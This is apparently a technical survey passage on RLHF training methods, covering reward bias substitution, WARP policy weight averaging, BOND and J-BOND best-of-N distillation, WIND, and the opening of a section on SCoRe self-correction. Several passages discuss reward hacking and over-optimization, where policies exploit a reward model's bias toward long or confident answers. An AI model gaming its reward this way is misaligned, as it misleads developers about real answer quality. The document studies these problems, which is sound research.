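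Correcting one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. With the strongest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left both confidence and accuracy at their starting levels. One likely reason is that shorter answers have less room for hedging, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher.

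Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias in preference training and found that none had enough published evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it elsewhere. They recommend testing a corrected reward model by optimizing against it from at least two starting policies, then measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy of the responses as well as their correctness.

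## WARP: averaging the weights of trained policies

WARM averages reward models. In June 2024, five months after WARM, much of the same Google DeepMind team applied weight averaging to the policy in *WARP*, short for Weight Averaged Rewarded Policies (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024). The method merges weights at three points in RLHF and then repeats the whole procedure. Google later used an improved version to train Gemma 3.

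WARP is meant to improve the trade-off between reward and KL, so the team compared policies by their reward at a given KL from the SFT model. They trained Gemma 7B on conversation prompts with a form of REINFORCE, usually for 9,000 steps per run.

### A moving anchor

In ordinary RLHF the reference policy is the SFT model throughout. WARP starts with the SFT model as the anchor but moves it 1% of the way toward the current policy after every training step:

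θ_anchor ← (1 − μ) · θ_anchor + μ · θ, with μ = 0.01.

The anchor is therefore an exponential moving average of the policy's weights, θ, in which recent versions count most. After 100 steps the SFT model still makes up 37% of the anchor, and after 500 steps less than 1%. If the policy moved at a steady pace, the anchor would trail it by about 100 steps. The penalty thus limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it eventually moves from the SFT model.

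| Anchor | β | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Reward rose fast, but KL reached 200 after about 1,000 steps and the team stopped the run |
| SFT model | 0.1 | Reward stalled near −0.62 |
| SFT model | 0.01 | Reward matched the moving anchor at low KL, then stalled near −0.46 |
| Moving average | 0.1 | Reward kept rising, and was higher at a given KL |

Only the differences between these rewards matter.

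The moving average may also be a better model than the policy it follows. Moving averages of policies trained with a fixed anchor matched or beat the policies themselves on reward at a given KL. Penalizing the policy for moving away from such an average would then pull it toward a slightly better version of itself. Halving μ or doubling β improved the trade-off marginally but slowed training. J-BOND, the practical algorithm for BOND, also uses a moving-average anchor.

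### Merging independent runs

WARP next trains several policies from the same starting weights, each with its own moving anchor. The runs differ only in the order of the prompts. WARP can then average the policies' weights, as WARM does with reward models, because averaging networks fine-tuned from the same starting point usually doesn't hurt performance.

The merge operates on each run's update, the difference δ = θ − θ_init between its final and starting weights. For two runs, spherical interpolation gives

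θ_merged = θ_init + [sin((1 − λ)Ω) / sin Ω] · δ₁ + [sin(λΩ) / sin Ω] · δ₂,

where Ω is the angle between the updates and λ is the weight on the second run, normally one-half. The algorithm does this separately for each of Gemma's 28 layers.

The angles between the updates were close to 90°. For two perpendicular updates of length 1, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the plain average is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71, so the merged model has moved back toward its starting point. The spherical merge gives (0.71, 0.71), which has length 1. With five perpendicular updates, the plain average would have length 0.45. The problem is milder in supervised fine-tuning, where the angles are typically between 40° and 80° and the average of two updates keeps 77% to 94% of their length.

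In the experiments, the spherical merge had a higher reward than either original policy, at slightly higher KL. The plain average mainly lowered the KL. Each additional policy, up to five, tended to increase reward under the spherical merge and reduce KL under plain averaging.

For two updates of equal length, though, the spherical midpoint in each layer is the plain average made longer. When the team extrapolated the plain average beyond its normal length, the two methods performed similarly at low KL, but the spherical merge still did better at high reward. Much of the spherical merge's benefit may therefore come from restoring the length of the update, which the formula does without tuning.

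It is less clear why a longer combined update should earn more reward than the originals. Merging may strengthen whatever the runs have in common, though the team did not test this. Suppose two updates of length 1 share a component of length 0.2 and are otherwise unrelated, which puts them about 88° apart. The plain average leaves the shared component at 0.2, while the spherical merge raises it to 0.28 and keeps the total length at 1.

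Ramé and colleagues took the right angles as a sign that the runs had followed diverse paths. That evidence is weak by itself, because random vectors in such a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. *GRRR* (2026) raises the same caution about comparing the updates from SFT and reinforcement learning. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning updates for different tasks were nearly perpendicular. Reinforcement learning changed only about 20% of parameters by more than 0.00001, compared with 93% for SFT.

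The spherical formula covers only two policies, so WARP merges larger groups one policy at a time, which weights them unequally. For example, three perpendicular updates get weights of 0.61, 0.61 and 0.50. The team called its extension "certainly suboptimal" but found that results varied little between repeated experiments.

### Interpolating back toward the start

The merged policy has a high reward and a high KL. WARP moves it part of the way back to the starting weights:

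θ_η = (1 − η) · θ_init + η · θ_merged.

Setting η = 1 gives the merged policy, and η = 0 gives the starting model. Values in between give different compromises without further training.

The step is worthwhile because KL falls faster than reward. If the merged policy has gained 0.40 in reward at a KL of 100, then in theory, at η = 0.3, the KL is at most 30 and the reward gain is at least 0.12. In the experiments, KL was almost proportional to η, while the policy kept more than a proportional share of the reward gain.

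The KL half of this argument is proved under the assumption that a model's outputs change linearly with its weights. The reward half is assumed, based on the measured curves. Together they imply only that interpolated policies lie above the straight line between the two endpoints on a plot of reward against KL. Experiments show that interpolated policies also beat the policies saved during training.

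Interpolating from a single run gained much less than interpolating from a merged pair. Averaging four checkpoints from one run didn't help, and WARM had found much the same for checkpoints from a single reward-model run. Training for longer and then interpolating further back gave better policies even at low KL.

### Repeating the cycle

The interpolated policy becomes the starting point for another round:

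1. Start M policies from the current weights, θ_init.
2. Train each with reinforcement learning against its own moving anchor.
3. Merge the M policies by spherical interpolation.
4. Move the result back toward θ_init, usually with η = 0.3, and use it as the new θ_init.

η works like a learning rate for the whole cycle. Starting the second round from η = 0.5 instead of 0.3 gave better results at high KL but worse results at KL below 65. A small η therefore suits a developer who can run more rounds. Merging the four policies trained from both starting points gave even better results but took twice the compute.

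The main experiment ran five rounds with two policies each. The first round took 9,000 steps per policy, the next two 7,000 and the last two 5,000. Each round reached a higher reward at a given KL than the one before, though the improvement shrank.

### How good were the policies?

The reward curves can't show whether the policies really improved. The WARM experiments used a larger control reward model as an independent check, but the WARP experiments already used the largest reward model available, so they had no equivalent. Some of the gain at high KL may therefore be reward hacking.

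The team therefore also compared the policies' answers on held-out prompts with those of models from Mistral, a French developer. An answer scored 0.5 if it was slightly better than the Mistral model's, 1 if better and 1.5 if much better. Worse answers got the corresponding negative scores, and ties got 0. Ramé and colleagues did not name the judge, but the work they cite for this procedure is about using language models as judges.

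| Policy | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.0 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 7B 1.1 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One run with a moving anchor | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, round 1 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, round 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 3 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, round 4 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 5 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The model trained with the moving anchor alone matched Gemma 1.1, so WARP's lead over that released model came from merging and repetition. By round three, WARP scored 0.11 higher against Mixtral than the single run did, equivalent to being rated "better" outright on about one more prompt in nine. Scores did not improve after that, and the small differences between rounds two and five may be noise.

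WARP also used about five times as much training, with 46,000 steps across all policies in its first three rounds, compared with 9,000 for a standard run. The team considered this "a feature rather than a bug" because it lets developers use extra computation to get a better policy. The merged policy takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one. But the experiments didn't compare WARP with a baseline given the same training computation, such as the best of several standard runs.

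The most striking results were on standard benchmarks, where the team compared the round-three policy with Gemma 7B 1.1.

| Benchmark | Gemma 7B 1.1 | WARP, round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 55.6 | 66.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 25.6 | 31.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 53.1 | 58.8 |
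| MMLU (knowledge) | 56.4 | 57.6 |

These gains are too broad to dismiss, but they can't be credited to merging, because Gemma 1.1 had its own training recipe and so differed from the WARP policy in more than the averaging. A comparison with the moving-anchor run would be informative, but the team did not publish benchmark scores for that run.

Another complication is that responses grew longer as KL rose, and third-round responses were longer than first-round ones at the same KL. Subtracting 0.0005 times a response's length from the reward reversed the trend. Merging a policy trained with this penalty and one trained without it gave shorter responses and a better balance of reward and KL than merging two policies trained the same way. The side-by-side scores, however, were not corrected for length.

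### Testing the restart and the anchor

In an independent experiment on restarting, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) reached a more cautious conclusion. For *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, they trained a 410-million-parameter policy for four rounds, with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. In each round, they collected new preference labels on the latest policy's responses and trained a new, much smaller reward model, whereas WARP uses the same reward model in every round.

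They compared three starting points for each round: the latest policy, a policy interpolated back as in WARP, and the original SFT model. Starting from the SFT model was the most reliable, and starting from the latest policy was worst. The interpolated policies improved every round but did not catch up with those started from the SFT model, and interpolation could not fix runs that had already over-optimized badly. A larger reward model helped interpolation considerably, and gains flattened after three rounds, as they had in WARP. The experiment did not include merging or moving anchors, so it shows only that interpolating back does not reliably fix reward hacking.

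Moving anchors have since proved useful in training models to reason, provided that the KL penalty applies to each token. WARP instead adds the penalty for a whole response to its reward, so training penalizes each token for how far all later tokens diverge from the anchor. This is a serious handicap in long chains of reasoning. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine. Across seven datasets, GRPO averaged 31.2% with a fixed anchor and 34.8% with a moving anchor and a penalty on each token. A version labeled "WARP", with a moving anchor and a whole-response penalty, averaged only 10.6%. That baseline did not include merging, so the result is evidence against WARP's form of the penalty, not the full method.

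Zhang and Ba also worked out when a moving anchor is stable. If α is the learning rate and c measures how sharply the policy's outputs respond to a change in its most sensitive direction, the gap between policy and anchor stays under control as long as

α · β · c < 2 − μ.

With WARP's μ of 0.01, the limit is 1.99, just below the 2 for a fixed anchor, so a slow-moving anchor is almost as stable. The derivation assumes that the gradient and the sensitivity change very slowly over the steps involved.

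### Merging policies since WARP

Developers now often merge policies trained for different skills. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares merging methods on five versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, each trained on one of mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use. The original model averaged 48.0 across nine benchmarks. A plain average of the five versions reached only 53.7, while methods that add up the updates or remove conflicts between them scored 60 to 61. This gap is expected from WARP's geometry, because averaging five nearly perpendicular updates shrinks them by more than half.

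Merging was not clearly the best option, though. A new model trained to imitate all five specialists scored 61.6. A single policy trained on all five kinds of task at once scored 61.2 and took 58% of the GPU time. WARP is different because its runs share one task, and it merges them to improve the result, not to combine skills.

Other work interpolates between the weights of two policies to control a trade-off. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained one policy with loose programming tests, which slow programs could pass, and another with strict ones. Interpolating between the two gave the same trade-off as training separate policies on tests of intermediate strictness. Extrapolating past the strict policy further reduced the number of programs that ran out of time or memory. On problems that both policies solved, the extrapolated policy's programs ran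 1.14 times as fast on average. But more programs gave wrong answers, so the share of problems solved hardly changed, and extrapolating much further made the model's output break down.

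## BOND: distilling best-of-N sampling into a model

BOND (Best-of-N Distillation) trains the policy so that a single response follows the same distribution as the best of N samples, which moves the extra computation of best-of-N sampling into training. Google DeepMind published the method in July 2024, a month after WARP, and the two papers share several authors. The company used J-BOND, the practical version of the method, to train several released Gemma models.

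### The best-of-N distribution

A policy can imitate best-of-N only if there is a formula for how probable each winning response is. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, derived one from the response's quantile, p(y), which is the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher than y. Response y wins if it takes one of the N places and the other N − 1 draws all score lower. If the reference policy π₀ almost never writes the same response twice, the probability of this is

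π_N(y) = π₀(y) · N · p(y)^(N−1).

With N = 4, best-of-N sampling makes a response at the 90th percentile of reward about 2.9 times as probable (4 × 0.9³). A median response becomes half as probable, and one at the 10th percentile falls to 0.4% of its original probability. No response can become more than N times as probable.

The KL divergence from the reference policy is the average of log(N · p^(N−1)) over winning responses, where p is the winner's quantile. This quantile is the highest of N uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, and its logarithm averages −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, as given earlier, or 0.64 for N = 4. By the same reasoning, the winner gets a higher reward than a fresh response from the reference policy with probability N/(N + 1), or 80% for N = 4.

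Real policies often sample the same response more than once, especially when answers are short. The exact probability that a response wins is then p(y)^N − p₋(y)^N, where p(y) is the response's quantile and p₋(y) is the share of responses that score strictly lower. In the earlier toy case, B's quantile is 1 and its p₋ is 0.8. Its probability of winning best-of-4 is therefore still 0.59, but the KL is 0.36 instead of 0.64.

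Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), all at Google, proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula is only an upper bound, although many papers had treated it as exact. With two equally likely responses, for example, the KL can never exceed log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The win rate of N/(N + 1) is also an upper bound, and with those two responses the true win rate never exceeds 75%.

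The KL formula is accurate when N² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1, which is usually true of long, open-ended answers. When Gemma 9B answered questions such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula already overstated the KL at about 20 draws. Plots that use the formula in such cases make best-of-N look worse than it is.

Beirami and colleagues also compared best-of-N with drawing responses until one passes a reward threshold, which is similar to ReST's filter but applied at sampling time. If one response in four passes, the threshold method takes four draws on average, wins 87.5% of comparisons and has a KL of 1.39. Best-of-8 wins 88.9% at a KL of 1.20. Best-of-N therefore has a higher win rate for a given KL, but needs more draws to reach a given win rate.

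### Best-of-N as a form of RLHF

The optimal RLHF policy multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/β), and best-of-N multiplies it by p^(N−1), which equals e^((N−1) log p). Best-of-N is therefore the optimal policy for an RLHF problem where the reward is log p and β is 1/(N − 1). Drawing more samples has the same effect as weakening the penalty, and for N = 4, β is one-third. Repeated responses add a small correction to the reward, but Sessa and colleagues dropped it after finding that it made little difference.

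This formula depends only on the order of the reward model's scores, so doubling every score or taking its exponential changes nothing. Suppose a reward model gives ordinary answers scores between 1 and 3 and gives one flawed answer a score of 50. Ordinary RLHF with β = 1 would multiply the flawed answer's probability, relative to any other answer's, by at least e^47. Best-of-4 would multiply its probability by at most 4.

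The logarithm also penalizes bad answers heavily. Moving from the 10th percentile to the median adds 1.61 to the reward, while moving from the median to the 90th adds only 0.59. Sessa and colleagues conjectured that these two features make BOND more robust to reward hacking than standard RLHF, but they did not test this. A test would need an independent judge, such as human raters or a separate "gold" reward model.

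There are reasons to doubt the conjecture. Ranking removes the effect of an unusually extreme score but not of a consistent bias. If the reward model overrates long answers, those answers will still have high quantiles. Gao and colleagues had also found that best-of-N over-optimizes as N grows.

The log-quantile reward is close to IPO's, which is the win probability p itself. The policy that maximizes p under a KL penalty has the highest possible win rate for its KL. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) showed in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that best-of-N comes very close to this win rate. Best-of-4 has a KL of 0.64 and wins 80.0% of comparisons, while the ideal policy with the same KL would win 80.4%.

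### Two directions of KL

BOND trains a policy π to match the best-of-N distribution π_N, which requires a measure of how far apart they are. The value of KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first.

The forward KL, KL(π_N ‖ π), averages over the winners of best-of-N. Reducing it amounts to ordinary supervised fine-tuning on those winners, as in RAFT. The backward KL, KL(π ‖ π_N), averages over the policy's own responses. Its gradient is

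−(N − 1) · E[∇log π(y) · (log p(y) − log(π(y)/π₀(y)) / (N − 1))],

which is the REINFORCE update for the RLHF problem above.

Suppose the target distribution gives each of two good answers half the time. A policy that gives only the first has a backward KL of log 2 and an infinite forward KL, because it never gives the second. A policy that gives each good answer 25% of the time and a bad answer 50% of the time has a forward KL of log 2 and an infinite backward KL. Reducing only the forward KL can therefore leave a policy spread too widely, while reducing only the backward KL can make it collapse onto a few answers.

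BOND uses a weighted mixture of the two, called the Jeffreys divergence after the statistician Harold Jeffreys:

(1 − λ) · KL(π_N ‖ π) + λ · KL(π ‖ π_N).

The backward part requires each response's quantile, which has to be estimated. The simplest way is to draw several responses from the reference policy and find the fraction that score no higher than the response in question. If 12 of 16 do, the estimate is 0.75.

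### Repeating a small N

A large N causes three problems. It weakens the KL penalty, which makes over-optimization more likely. It requires N draws per training example for the forward part. It also amplifies errors in the estimated quantile, because the formula raises the quantile to the power N − 1. If the true quantile is 0.70 and the estimate is 0.75, the response's computed probability is 7% too high for N = 2 and 2.8 times the correct value for N = 16.

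Iterative BOND avoids this by keeping N small and repeating the procedure. In each round, the policy learns to match best-of-N sampling from an anchor, and the trained policy becomes the next anchor. The best of four responses, each itself the best of four, is the best of 16. In general, M rounds of best-of-N equal one round of best-of-N^M, so ten rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to best-of-1,024. The equivalence is exact only if the policy matches its target perfectly in every round.

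### J-BOND step by step

J-BOND is the version that Google DeepMind designed for large models. It uses best-of-2, the Jeffreys divergence and an anchor that moves continuously. One training step runs as follows:

1. For each prompt, the current policy writes one response and the anchor writes two. The reward model scores all three.
2. For the forward part, the policy trains to imitate the better of the two anchor responses.
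3. For the backward part, the policy's response gets a reward of −log 16, or −2.77, if it scores lower than both anchor responses, and 0 otherwise.
4. The algorithm subtracts log(π/π_anchor) from this reward, which is the KL penalty with β = 1/(2 − 1) = 1. It can also subtract a baseline, such as the average result for the other responses in the batch.
5. A policy-gradient step updates the policy with the resulting number.
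6. An extra KL penalty, with strength γ, further limits how far the policy moves from the anchor.
7. The anchor's weights move a fraction η of the way toward the policy's, as in WARP.

The pseudocode in both published versions of *BOND* gives the extra penalty the wrong sign, which would push the policy away from the anchor. This looks like a misprint, because a larger γ slowed the policy's movement in the experiments.

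The number −log 16 replaces a quantile estimate that would be very noisy with only two samples. A response at quantile p scores lower than both anchor responses with probability (1 − p)². At the median this is ¼, so the expected reward is −¼ log 16, which equals log 0.5, the exact log quantile. Sessa and colleagues chose the constant to match at that point, and elsewhere the match is approximate:

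| Quantile of the response | Exact reward, log p | Expected J-BOND reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −2.72 |
| 0.10 | −2.30 | −2.25 |
| 0.25 | −1.39 | −1.56 |
| 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.75 | −0.29 | −0.17 |
| 0.90 | −0.11 | −0.03 |

The approximation is good for most responses but penalizes the very worst too lightly. It also barely separates good responses from excellent ones, so improvement from good to excellent must come mostly from the imitation step. Giving a partial reward to responses that beat only one of the two anchor samples brought no gain.

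At the start of training, the policy and the anchor are identical, so a third of the policy's responses should lose to both anchor responses, which makes the average reward −0.92. Subtracting this baseline gives a weight of −1.85 to a response that loses to both and +0.92 to any other. A single weight is crude, since a below-average response that happens to beat one weak anchor sample becomes more probable. Averaged over many prompts, the weights come close to the values in the table.

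### Experiments on summaries

The first experiments used XSum news summaries, with a T5 policy and a reward model that estimates whether the article supports the summary. Sessa and colleagues trained with N set to 4, 8 and 16, estimating quantiles from 16 samples per prompt. Training on an equal mixture of forward and backward KL brought the policy closer to the best-of-N distribution, by both measures, than training on either alone. The mixture raised the average log quantile about as much as the backward KL did, and more than the forward KL did.

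They then compared these runs with iterative BOND, which used best-of-2 or best-of-4 and replaced the anchor every 1,000 steps. The ordinary runs leveled off, sooner for smaller N, while the iterative runs kept gaining reward. At a given KL, the two kinds of run had essentially the same quantiles. Iterating removed the need to choose N and saved samples, but it didn't improve the trade-off between reward and KL.

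Another experiment replaced sample counting with a language model that predicts a response's quantile from the prompt. The model learned from one reference sample per prompt, and the policy came about as close to best-of-8 as it did with counting. This method requires training a second model, though, and J-BOND does not use it.

### Experiments on Gemma

The team used J-BOND to train Gemma 2B and 7B on conversation prompts with a large existing reward model. On the 7B model, an anchor that moved 2% of the way toward the policy at every step gave the same reward as one replaced every 50 steps, at a much lower KL. On the 2B model, the reward rose faster when the anchor moved faster. Increasing the extra KL penalty, with γ up to 2, slowed the policy's movement and improved the reward at a given KL.

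The main experiment compared J-BOND with REINFORCE on Gemma 7B. REINFORCE used a fixed anchor and four values of β (0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1), and its results varied widely with β. J-BOND's reward rose throughout training while its KL grew at a steady rate. At a given KL, its reward was higher than that of any REINFORCE run. Each J-BOND step also took more compute, because it drew three responses per prompt while REINFORCE drew two.

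According to Sessa and colleagues, an advantage of J-BOND is that developers don't have to choose a regularization strength in advance. Developers still have to decide when to stop training, however, because a policy that keeps moving away from the SFT model will eventually over-optimize.

All of these comparisons use curves of reward and KL, with reward measured by the same model used to train the policies. As with WARP, they show that the method optimizes that reward model efficiently, but not whether the answers improved. The abstract of the July 2024 paper reports gains on several benchmarks, but the paper has no table of them.

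The conference version of *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) compared the best J-BOND checkpoint with the best REINFORCE checkpoint. The first three rows of the table below give Gemini's scores for each policy's answers against those of a Mistral model. The scale is the same as for WARP, where 1 means "better" and 0 means a tie.

| Test | REINFORCE | J-BOND |
|---|---|---|
| Against Mistral 7B v1 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
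| Against Mistral 7B v2 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Against Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.6 | 31.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 45.4 | 54.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 26.8 | 28.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 53.3 | 54.1 |

J-BOND leads on every row, but Sessa and colleagues are generous in calling the lead significant, as they give no error ranges. The largest gap in the judged comparisons is only 0.03, which amounts to a rating of "better" on three more prompts in a hundred. Both GPQA scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions. The strongest result is the gain of almost nine points on GSM8K.

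The REINFORCE baseline also had a fixed anchor, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of imitating best-of-2 from the effect of moving the anchor. In the WARP experiments, REINFORCE with a moving anchor scored almost the same as J-BOND against Mistral 7B v2 and Mixtral. The prompts and reward models may have differed, but a moving-anchor baseline might well have matched J-BOND in the judged comparisons.

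### Variational best-of-N and BoNBoN

Two university groups worked on the same idea at about the same time. One of them, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) at ETH Zürich, derived the same distribution in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*. Their method, vBoN, minimizes only the backward KL, using PPO. It keeps the original policy as its anchor and needs a fixed N, but raising N adds no computation because N only sets the strength of the KL penalty.

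vBoN estimates quantiles more carefully than J-BOND does. Before training, it draws many responses to each prompt from the reference policy and stores their scores. Amini and colleagues tested how many it needs on 5,000 movie-review prompts. The distribution of rewards estimated from 250 samples was statistically indistinguishable from one estimated from 600 on every prompt. With 100 samples the two differed on 1.14% of prompts, and with 5 on 6.14%. Using only 32 samples took ten minutes on one GPU and still gave competitive policies.

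Amini and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model to write positive movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward model. They used several methods at many penalty strengths and marked the runs that no other run beat on both reward and KL. Half of those runs used vBoN, 33% used PPO, 10% used DPO and 7% used BoNBoN. When they measured win rate instead of reward, vBoN again accounted for half and DPO for 42%. Best-of-N sampling itself did better than any trained policy.

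They also trained 2.8-billion-parameter models on Reddit summaries and scored them with a separate, larger reward model, which the Gemma experiments did not do. vBoN with N = 100 clearly beat PPO at low sampling temperature, which favors the most probable words. At higher temperatures the two were about equal.

BoNBoN, from Gui and colleagues, needs no reward for each new response. It draws N responses to a prompt and trains on the best and the worst, with a loss that combines imitation of the best with an IPO-like squared loss on the pair. IPO's target margin depends on a constant that the developer must choose, but here the best-of-N formula determines it. The average gap between the log-ratios of the best and the worst response is

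(N − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1)),

which is 1 for N = 2 and 5.5 for N = 4. The number of draws grows with N, as in best-of-N itself. In Amini and colleagues' summarization experiments, BoNBoN and DPO were competitive at low temperatures but fell well behind at higher ones. That is a rival group's test of the method, with a recommended default for the balance between its two losses.

Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with vBoN on Gemma 7B and found that J-BOND had a higher reward at the same KL for every N from 4 to 512. But they replaced vBoN's stored samples with J-BOND's crude reward from two anchor responses, arguing that precomputing quantiles is impractical for millions of prompts. At 200 samples each, a million prompts would need 200 million responses. The experiment therefore shows that J-BOND makes better use of a crude reward, but not how it compares with vBoN as designed.

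### Where repeated best-of-N ends

Each round of iterative BOND improves on the last, but the original paper didn't work out what the process converges to. In *Faster WIND*, Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), at Carnegie Mellon and Google DeepMind, showed that repeated best-of-N converges to the Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, in which a response's reward is the logarithm of its chance of matching or beating the opponent's response.

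If nothing ties the policy to its starting point, the equilibrium policy gives only the responses that the reward model scores highest. J-BOND's extra KL penalty wouldn't prevent this, because its anchor moves with the policy. Yang and colleagues proved that mixing some of the original policy back into each round leads instead to the equilibrium of a game with a KL penalty.

Replacing the log win rate with the win rate turns this into the game from Nash learning. The two games have nearly the same equilibrium when the KL penalty is weak, and the Nash learning game is easier to solve. Yang and colleagues call their algorithm WIND, for "win rate dominance". In its exact form, each step shrinks the KL from the equilibrium by a factor of at least 1 + ηβ, where η is the step size. With η and β both set to 0.1, a thousand steps reduce the KL to less than 0.01% of its starting value. At the same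 β, Nash-MD is guaranteed only to bring the KL below 0.8 after a thousand steps. Both guarantees apply to policies that store a separate probability for each response.

The practical version of WIND draws two responses to each prompt from the current policy, judges which is better, and fits the policy's updated outputs to the result with a squared loss. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. They compared it with a variant of J-BOND and with SPPO, a self-play method that estimates win rates from several responses per prompt. These are the scores after the third round:

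| Method | GSM8K | HellaSwag (common sense) | MMLU (knowledge) | MT-Bench (chat, judged by GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 74.91 | 80.86 | 65.60 | 7.91 |
| J-BOND variant | 76.12 | 77.36 | 65.83 | 7.78 |
| WIND | 77.18 | 79.31 | 65.87 | 8.20 |

WIND also generated its training data faster than the other two. The differences on MMLU are negligible. The WIND team adapted J-BOND themselves, building on SPPO's code. This variant's score on MT-Bench, which tests answer quality, fell slightly in each round, from 7.86 to 7.78, whereas J-BOND's reward curves on Gemma improve steadily.

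### Best-of-N theory since BOND

Other work has examined whether best-of-N is worth imitating. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proved that, for long responses, best-of-N behaves almost like the optimal RLHF policy at the same KL. The proof assumes that a model chooses each token independently of earlier ones, which no useful language model does. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the result to models in which each token depends on a limited number of earlier ones, but it requires the reward to be a sum of local parts, so it does not cover reward models that score a whole answer at once.

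The equivalence also requires N to grow exponentially with response length. At a KL budget of 0.05 per token, a 100-token summary needs about e⁵, or 150, draws. A 1,000-token answer would need e⁵⁰, which is too many to sample directly. This is a reason to distill in rounds, since about 72 rounds of best-of-2 would be equivalent to e⁵⁰ draws if each round worked perfectly.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) shows that best-of-N with a well-chosen N achieves the optimal win rate under mild conditions on the reward model and the starting policy, while the alternatives proposed in earlier work do not. Some theorists had concluded that best-of-N makes poor statistical use of an imperfect reward model. The paper attributes that conclusion to the use of expected true reward as the metric, whereas developers usually train and evaluate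 with pairwise comparisons.

The log quantile also appears in reward-model training. Developers often build preference pairs by drawing N responses and pairing the best with a rejected one, as West-of-N does. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on such pairs learns log(π_N/π₀) plus a constant if the rejected response is an independent draw from the same policy. When responses rarely repeat, this equals (N − 1) · log p plus a constant, where log p is BOND's reward.

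In practice, the rejected response usually comes from the same batch of N, and the result then only approaches a fixed target of this kind as N grows. A larger N makes each pair easier to learn from because the two responses differ more, but it leaves out comparisons between middling responses. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when preference labels are scarce and a small N when generating responses takes most of the compute.

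## SCoRe and GenRM: training models to correct themselves and to check answers

Most of the methods covered so far train on the preferences of people or other models. ReST-EM instead filtered a model's samples by whether the answer was correct, and two Google DeepMind papers from 2024 use correctness in other ways. GenRM, from August, trains a model to judge whether a solution is correct, and SCoRe, from September, trains a model to revise its own answers.

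A correctness signal can't overrate an answer for being long or polite, but it requires problems whose answers a computer can check.

### Why fine-tuning on corrections fails

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) reported that asking a model to look for mistakes in its own answers did not improve its reasoning unless it also received outside feedback, such as the results of running its code. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) attributed earlier reports of success to lenient tests. Some of these tests gave the model access to correct answers during revision, and one used a weak prompt for the first attempt, which made the first answer easy to improve on.

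The SCoRe paper measured how well Gemini 1.5 Flash corrects itself on 500 problems from MATH. After each answer, right or wrong, the same prompt warned the model that its solution might contain an error and asked for a corrected version. Accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second, because the model changed three in ten of its right answers to wrong ones.

The team tried two ways of fine-tuning the model on good corrections. For STaR, the model attempted each problem twice, and the team trained it on the exchanges that went from a wrong answer to a right one. For Pair-SFT, the team paired a wrong solution with a right solution to the same problem and treated the pair as a correction. They then repeated both methods with extra examples in which both answers were right. "Fixed" and "spoiled" below are shares of all 500 problems.

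| Training examples | First answer right | Second answer right | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR, wrong to right | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR, with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT, wrong to right | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT, with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

Every example in the original STaR data contained a mistake, so the model could not learn when to leave an answer alone. Adding examples in which both attempts were right mostly stopped the model from spoiling right answers, but it also mostly stopped the model from fixing wrong ones, and with Pair-SFT the second attempt did not change the outcome of any problem. The fine-tuned models often repeated their solutions without any edits, which Kumar and colleagues call "behavior collapse".

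The other failure is a mismatch between the training data and the model's own outputs, which also occurs in offline preference training. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model became better at correcting solutions written by the original model but worse at correcting its own, because its mistakes had changed.

### SCoRe's two stages

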